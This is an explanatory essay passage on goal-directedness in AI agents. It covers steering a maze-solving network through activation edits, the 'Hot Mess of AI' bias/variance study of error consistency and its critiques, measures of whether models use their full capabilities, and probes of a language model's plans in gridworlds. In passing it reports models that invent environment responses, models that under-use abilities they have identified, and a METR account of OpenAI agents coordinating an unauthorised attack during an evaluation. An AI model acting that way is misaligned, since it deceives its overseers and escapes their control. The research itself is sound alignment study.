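In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of the mouse networks that Langosco's team had trained. During training, the cheese was always in the 5×5 area at the top right of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes went to the top right corner instead.

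The researchers collected about 5,000 mazes with a "decision square", where the mouse has to choose between the cheese and the corner. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. A statistical model was right 82.4% of the time using three features of the maze: the straight-line distances from the cheese to the corner and to the decision square, and the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese. The model made almost two fifths fewer errors than always predicting "cheese" would, which is good evidence that the choice depends on context, but much of the choice remains unexplained.

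An agent with a single objective could also behave like this. It might value both the cheese and the corner, prefer shorter routes, and choose the better option in each maze. But its choice should then depend on the length of the route rather than the straight-line distance. Cheese two squares away may be behind a wall and take 20 steps to reach. Mini and colleagues found that straight-line distance still helped to predict the choice after they accounted for the number of steps. Seeing cheese nearby seems to activate the agent's pursuit of it, as shard theory predicts. A planner with a crude estimate of distance might show the same pattern, so this is only moderate evidence against a single objective.

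Mini and colleagues found 11 channels, out of 128 about halfway through the network, that are active at the position of the cheese. To test whether the network uses them, they replaced these channels' activations with those from another maze. The most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in that maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place.

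Setting one of 32,768 activations to a large positive value often sent the mouse to the corresponding part of the maze. The mouse sometimes ignored the edited location, as it sometimes ignores real cheese, and it was harder to send it to squares far from the path to the top right corner. Nobody has done the similar experiment of marking an empty square as a target in the Sokoban network.

To measure the effect, the researchers removed the cheese and calculated how likely the mouse was to make each correct step towards a chosen square. Averaged over the squares of 13×13 mazes, the probability per step was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Putting real cheese on the square raised the probability further, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

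The destination is therefore partly an input that someone can change, as in the general-purpose search that Wentworth describes. But the experiment doesn't show that a search uses this input. The rest of the network could consist of heuristics for moving through a maze towards whatever place the channels indicate. The edits also didn't remove the mouse's attraction to the corner, so an engineer who replaced "cheese" with another destination would still have a mouse that sometimes went to the corner.

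### Whether goal-directedness depends on the observer

All these experiments depend on someone choosing which outcomes to count. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), Rajcic and Søgaard argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score like that of MacDermott and colleagues measures only how well a formal model that someone chose fits a system.

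Some of their examples concern goals that the agent can't affect. If there is no cheese in the maze, no strategy for getting cheese is better than a random walk. If a black hole will swallow the mouse whichever way it goes, a mouse that wants to reach the black hole behaves like any other. The measure gives a score of 0 here because the agent's decisions don't affect the outcome. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that 0 is then also the highest possible score, and that whether a decision affects the outcome can depend on how one sets up the model. Still, 0 seems right if the score measures evidence, since watching a mouse in a maze without cheese can't show whether it wants cheese. Testing for that goal requires a maze that contains some.

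Deciding how specifically to describe the goal is harder. A mouse that goes to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, any food, or food within the next minute, and its behaviour fits all four descriptions. Researchers can rule out some descriptions by changing one feature at a time, as Brown and Young did when they varied colour and shape separately. But researchers can only vary the features they think of, and there are always others.

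Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside the network doesn't avoid the difficulty. Researchers who find a channel that responds to cheese still have to decide whether it represents cheese or a small patch of a certain colour. They add that modelling goals is much harder when several agents respond to each other's choices, though this matters little in mazes with only one agent.

The measures' designers had already accepted part of the objection. Orseau and colleagues say that whether something is an agent depends on what the observer knows and can compute. MacDermott and colleagues warn that their score depends heavily on the chosen variables. If those variables include the agent's own actions, every policy that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the highest possible score, which is the same problem as in Shah's argument about utility functions. If the variables leave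 out what the agent really pursues, the score may be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that the score measures the evidence that a set of variables provides, and that a low score doesn't establish that the agent has no goal.

This makes the measures relative, but not arbitrary. Two researchers who agree on the mazes, the variables and the possible goals should get the same score for the same policy. Some findings also don't depend on what we call a goal. For example, editing the right activation changes the mouse's direction, whether or not we say that the activation represents a goal.

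Whether planning is found to make agents more coherent could still depend on which variables an observer records. In the gridworld tests with a key, a door and coins, an observer who records only whether the agent touches a coin will rate the coin planner as more coherent than the door planner. The door planner will rate higher if the observer compares the training level with the two-coin level and records only the room where each agent finishes.

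## Whether longer deliberation makes language-model agents more consistent

The mouse in the cheese maze chooses each move in a single pass through its network. A language model can write pages of reasoning before it acts, and use them to restate its goal, compare options and catch mistakes. Longer reasoning might therefore help it keep to its goal, but it also creates more chances for error.

### How reward produces deliberation

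Developers start with a model that can already continue text. They give it problems whose answers a program can check, such as equations or coding tasks with tests, and have it write many attempts, each with reasoning followed by an answer. Reinforcement learning then makes the text of successful attempts more likely.

In the simplest version of this training, the reward depends only on the final answer, so nobody specifies how the model should reason. If attempts that double-check a result succeed more often, the model learns to double-check. It learns to deliberate in much the same way that the Sokoban network learned to plan, and like that network, it tends to do better with extra computation before it acts.

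Deliberation is broader than planning, though. A model that works through an equation isn't representing a sequence of future actions. Text that an agent writes before acting isn't necessarily a plan either, since the letters that Hanna and Corrado's gridworld agent produced only had to trigger behaviors it already had.

### Separating consistent errors from varied ones

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong outcome or by behaving erratically. They ran each model at least 30 times on the same question and split its expected error into two parts:

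$$\text{Error}=\text{Bias}^2+\text{Variance}.$$

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one. Variance measures how much its individual answers differ from that average. For a set of questions $q_i$, they define error-incoherence as variance's share of the total error:

$$\text{Error-incoherence}=\frac{\sum_i \text{Variance}(q_i)}{\sum_i \text{Error}(q_i)}.$$

Their main results for multiple-choice questions measure error with KL divergence, but squared error shows the same trends and is easier to work with. Write each answer as a list of numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. If $y$ is the correct answer, $f$ is the model's answer on one attempt and $\bar f$ is its average answer, then

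$$\mathbb{E}\lVert y-f\rVert^2=\lVert y-\bar f\rVert^2+\mathbb{E}\lVert f-\bar f\rVert^2.$$

Suppose a question has four options and A is correct. The table shows the result for five models.

| Model's answers | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B half the time, C half the time | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| B, C and D equally often | 2 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
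| A half the time, B half the time | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A nine times in ten, otherwise B | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

The first two models are equally wrong, but the first makes the same error every time and scores 0. The second model's answers average to half B and half C. The squared distance from that average to A is $1^2+0.5^2+0.5^2=1.5$, and the remaining 0.5 of the total error of 2 is variance, so the second model scores 0.25.

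The model in the last row always makes the same mistake when it is wrong, yet it scores 0.9. In general, a model that is right with probability $p$ and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer scores exactly $p$. A model can therefore score high because it is usually right, even if its errors are all alike.

### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks included difficult science questions (GPQA), general-knowledge questions (MMLU), questions about safety-related attitudes, and SWE-bench, in which an agent fixes problems in real software and unit tests check its code. They varied the worked examples in the prompt for GPQA and MMLU, so some of the variance on those two tasks reflects sensitivity to the prompt.

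The researchers sorted the questions by how long the models reasoned about them on average. Error-incoherence rose with reasoning length for every model and task, though at different rates. On GPQA, the Qwen3 models had almost the same error-incoherence scores and slopes whatever their size, even though the larger ones answered more questions correctly. On SWE-bench, error-incoherence rose with the number of actions the agent took. When asked a question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between the two options on nearly every attempt, but this was an extreme case that the researchers selected for its high variance.

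The models also reasoned for longer on questions they found hard, and difficulty alone could raise the score even if the longer reasoning had no effect. Suppose a model always gets nine of ten easy questions right and always gives the same wrong answer to the tenth. Its only error is consistent, so it scores 0. If the model instead gets each of ten hard questions right half the time and otherwise gives one particular wrong answer, it scores 0.5.

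To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question into those with more reasoning than the median for that question and those with less. Accuracy was similar in the two groups, but error-incoherence was substantially higher in the group with longer reasoning. A similar comparison on SWE-bench, based on the number of actions, gave the same result.

This rules out the explanation that the longer attempts came from harder questions. But *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*, posted on the forum LessWrong, offers a different one. Short plausible arguments might support only one or two of a question's options, while longer ones could support more. The longer attempts would then give more varied answers because of the question, whichever model was answering.

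Indecision could also explain both the longer reasoning and the inconsistency. If a model wavers between B and C, it reasons for longer, and its final answer depends on where it happens to stop. In both comparisons, the researchers observed how long the model reasoned but did not control it, so neither shows that longer reasoning caused the inconsistency.

### Changing the amount of reasoning

Developers let users set a reasoning budget, which affects how long a model thinks before it answers. On GPQA, larger budgets improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. This comparison is more direct evidence on whether deliberation makes a model consistent, because the researchers chose the budget in advance.

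The two results are compatible. Within a given budget, an unusually long attempt may be a sign that the model is struggling, while a larger budget gives it more room to recover. Hägele and colleagues think better backtracking and error correction probably explain the improvement, but companies don't publish how their budgets work. The researchers also counted how often Qwen3 wrote "Wait", which may signal that it is reconsidering, though not necessarily correcting, its answer. The frequency of "Wait" had no clear relation to error-incoherence on GPQA, and on MMLU, questions with more frequent "Wait"s had higher error-incoherence.

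Averaging several answers had a stronger effect. The researchers collected 320 answers to each GPQA question from o4-mini and averaged them in groups of up to 32. As statistical theory predicts, the variance was inversely proportional to group size and the bias stayed the same. In the example with B and C, averaging independent pairs of answers halves the variance to 0.25 and reduces error-incoherence from 0.25 to 0.14, so the averaged answers are more consistent, but they still give no weight to A.

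A model can answer an exam question 32 times and average the results, but agents usually can't do this with their actions, because an action such as deleting a file may be impossible to undo. An agent's errors can therefore accumulate over a long task unless it notices and repairs them.

### Size and learning to pursue an objective

Larger models were not reliably more consistent. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy MMLU questions, but on the hardest questions it stayed level or rose with size, although the rise was noisy. Gemma 3 models, which were not trained as reasoning models, showed a similar pattern when asked to reason step by step, so the pattern may have little to do with using reward to train models to deliberate.

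RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that the paper's abstract emphasises the settings where larger models had less consistent errors, although in most experiments consistency stayed the same or improved with size. In their revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues say that the relationship between model size and consistency varies, and they describe the effect of longer tasks as their most robust finding.

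One of their experiments is more relevant to learned planners. They trained small transformers (47,000 to 5 million parameters) to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. The transformers then had to generate whole sequences of steps on their own. As model size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers conclude that the models learned the correct objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

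RobertM replies that the small models' bias came from a lack of ability, not from a tendency to aim at something else. This seems right, because every training example came from an algorithm heading for the lowest point, and the test used the same target. The experiment, like the red-door agent's training mazes, had no other target that could reveal a different objective.

### Inconsistent answers and stable goals

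Hägele and colleagues infer that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, they will probably fail in inconsistent ways that don't correspond to any stable goal. Their blog post compares such failures to industrial accidents and gives the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant, gets distracted by French poetry and causes a meltdown.

The exam questions are a weak basis for this inference because they give a model with a misdirected goal few outcomes to pursue. If a model always gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question, it probably has a misconception about chemistry, not a goal of producing that answer. In the CoinRun experiments, the agent could pursue the end of the level instead of the coin. An agent that ran past the coin in the same way every time would have an error-incoherence of 0.

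Varied answers can also serve a single goal. A model whose main goal is to finish quickly may guess, and its guesses will differ from one attempt to the next. A commenter on RobertM's post pointed out that randomising is the best strategy in some games. A good rock-paper-scissors player, for example, changes moves unpredictably because an opponent could easily exploit a fixed pattern.

The measure can also give a high incoherence score to an agent that pursues the same wrong outcome each time it fails. Suppose an agent goes to the door in nine attempts out of ten and to a red vase in the tenth. Its error-incoherence is 0.9, like that of the last model in the table, although it goes to the vase every time it fails. RobertM similarly argues that a model whose variance is a thousand times its bias would have highly incoherent errors by this measure, but could still coherently pursue something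 its users don't want.

A reply from the paper's side accepted part of the criticism. It called "coherence" a confusing name and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead, because the experiments did not measure how often models make errors or whether the errors within one attempt are related. The revised paper uses the term "error-incoherence". An agent could persistently pursue one goal within each attempt but switch goals between attempts, which would make its errors inconsistent across attempts.

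A later reply defended the paper's relevance to safety, arguing that if a model sometimes pursues a goal it wasn't trained to pursue, it is better for that goal to differ between copies of the model and over time, since the copies are then less likely to work towards the same harmful end. That is true, but the experiments measured answers to questions with known solutions, and the researchers acknowledge that their method can't easily measure open-ended or hidden goals.

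Another commenter gave a better argument that inconsistent failures are some evidence against competent pursuit of a wrong goal. A competent planner with a fixed but wrong goal can usually work out the best plan for that goal, so it should tend to fail in the same way each time. It would have reason to vary its behaviour only if randomising worked at least as well. A model that chose a new goal at random each time would also tend to lose track of its goal during a long task and undo its own work. The same commenter called the results extremely weak evidence about much more capable AI, which seems fair.

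*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the aggregate score combines errors from at least three mechanisms, which need different remedies. For example, a model that loses track of its goal could get the same score as one that makes too little effort.

### Failing to use an ability

An agent may give poor answers because it can't do better or because it doesn't use the abilities it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

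$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[R_\pi]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_c^*}]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}.$$

Here $R_\pi$ is the model's result on the task, $R_{\pi_0}$ is the result of acting at random, and $R_{\pi_c^*}$ is the best result possible with the model's capabilities. A model that makes full use of limited capabilities scores 1 even if its result is poor.

In one task, the model is given three to five blocks and has to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. The blocks are between 5 and 10 centimetres high, but the model can learn their heights only through noisy measurements, which it may repeat as often as it likes. To estimate the model's capability, the researchers separately ask it to find the height of a single block. They then simulate how tall its towers would be if its errors in the full task were no larger than in the separate one. If random towers average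 15 centimetres, the simulated towers average 17 and the model's actual towers average 16.5, its score is $(16.5-15)/(17-15)=0.75$.

In other tasks, the model has to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In some versions it also has to build the towers, while the environment sometimes replaces its action with a random one or shows it an irrelevant Wikipedia passage.

Most models did not fully use their capabilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them several times, and then built its towers without doing so. Three of its readings were above 10 centimetres, so they must have been wrong, and the towers were suboptimal. The model had identified a better way to pursue the goal while deliberating, but did not act on it.

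In this case, the variation between attempts would come largely from the random measurements, but the model fails for the same reason each time, because it stops measuring too early. Splitting its final errors into bias and variance would not reveal that cause.

The models may also make little effort because they are pursuing other goals. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained them to keep their answers short or finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block ten times. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results in the two-block task, but not nearly to the level its measured abilities would allow. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness overall, and the models ranked in roughly the same order across the four main tasks.

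The method assumes that the model understands how the parts of the task fit together, because if it doesn't, a planning failure will look like a lack of effort. It also assumes that the model tries hard on the separate parts, since otherwise the researchers will underestimate its capability. The researchers checked the models' reasoning and found that the models nearly always had the right general approach. The length of the text didn't explain the drop in performance.

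The experiment doesn't show what training models to deliberate adds. The tested models could reason before each action, but the researchers couldn't systematically test "thinking" models because the ones they tried often made up the environment's responses instead of waiting for them. This is a different kind of failure, since an agent that invents its measurements may still reason carefully towards its goal, but from false information.

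### What reasoning does to a plan

False beliefs also seem to explain many errors in the gridworld experiments of Arghal and colleagues. Their agent, GPT-OSS-20B, saw the whole grid as text and reasoned before each step. On average, 97.3% of its moves were optimal in 7×7 grids but only 78.7% in 15×15 grids. All of its moves were optimal in grids with no internal walls, compared with 66.6% in the densest mazes. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference.

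These results fit an agent that keeps the same goal but finds some grids harder. The researchers trained probes to reconstruct a map of the grid from the model's activations before it began to reason. The probes identified around 70% of squares correctly and usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were suboptimal on the real grid were optimal on the reconstructed map.

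This suggests that the agent often heads for the right goal using an inaccurate map, though some matches would occur by chance because there are only four possible moves. Overall, the reconstructed map predicted the agent's moves slightly less well than the real grid did, perhaps because the probes had to pick a single location each for the agent and the goal when the network represented those locations imprecisely.

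The agent's beliefs about the map don't explain all its lapses. It occasionally detoured for a useless key, and most of its non-optimal moves were toward the key, which suggests that an association from training interferes with its pursuit of the assigned goal. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the agent picked up the key 67.3% of the time. It reached the goal in 71.4% of these runs, compared with 75.5% in identical grids without the key.

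Arghal and colleagues then compared the activations before and after reasoning. The probes' accuracy in decoding the map fell from 75% to 60%. Another probe predicted the agent's next ten moves all at once. Its accuracy on the first move rose from 41.5% before reasoning to 66.5% afterwards, but from the fifth move on, it was more accurate using the activations from before reasoning. It predicted all of the first five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, which is low but far above the 0.1% expected from random guessing.

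Reasoning therefore seems to shift what these activations encode from the longer route to the next step. This may be useful, since the agent outputs only one move at a time and can reason again before the next. The longer plan may also remain in the written reasoning, where the model can reread it, so finding less of the plan in these activations doesn't show that the model has abandoned it.

The probes also don't show that a plan controls the moves. When the researchers replaced activations in a single layer with those from a grid with a different agent or goal position, the agent's move didn't change in any of 456 trials. The move did change when they replaced activations in all the layers they tested at once. The relevant information may be spread across layers, but the evidence that a plan controls the moves is weaker here than in Sokoban, where edits to the plan often sent a box along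 a particular new route.

The agent ran with low reasoning effort because at higher settings it often failed to finish reasoning in large, dense grids. In another test, where it could see only nearby parts of the grid, it walked back and forth unnecessarily, bumped into walls and returned to known dead ends, even with higher reasoning effort. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a stronger model, didn't bump into walls, but it also backtracked needlessly and went towards dead ends. Its reasoning focused on its current position and largely ignored its past moves.

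Arghal and colleagues suspect that training on mathematics and coding problems doesn't carry over to exploring mazes. If so, a model can learn to deliberate well in one domain without learning to pursue goals persistently in another. But they did not test this explanation by training models on mazes, and GPT-5.1-Thinking is no longer a recent model.

### Keeping to a goal over long tasks

In the discussion of the paper by Hägele and colleagues, one commenter objected that AI companies are working to make models complete longer tasks, which requires the models to keep pursuing the same outcome. The commenter cited tests by METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. A reply defending the paper argued that companies are reducing the total number of errors, not choosing how the remaining errors divide into bias and variance.

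These positions can both be true, for example on a task scored only as pass or fail. If an agent passes with probability $p$, its expected error is $1-p$ and its variance is $p(1-p)$, so its error-incoherence, the variance divided by the error, is $p$. If further training raises its success rate from 50% to 95%, its error-incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.95, even though it completes the task far more reliably. The SWE-bench experiment scores each unit test as pass or fail, so higher error-incoherence there can come from code that passes more often.

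Hägele and colleagues tested their models in the summer of 2025, and later agents have shown more sustained behaviour. In August 2026, METR described a large group of OpenAI agents that worked together on an unauthorised attack during an evaluation. Unrelated mistakes would not easily explain this coordination.

An agent can still work persistently toward a goal other than the one it was assigned. For example, some of the reasoning models that Menon and colleagues tested failed to correct a portfolio that had already drifted.
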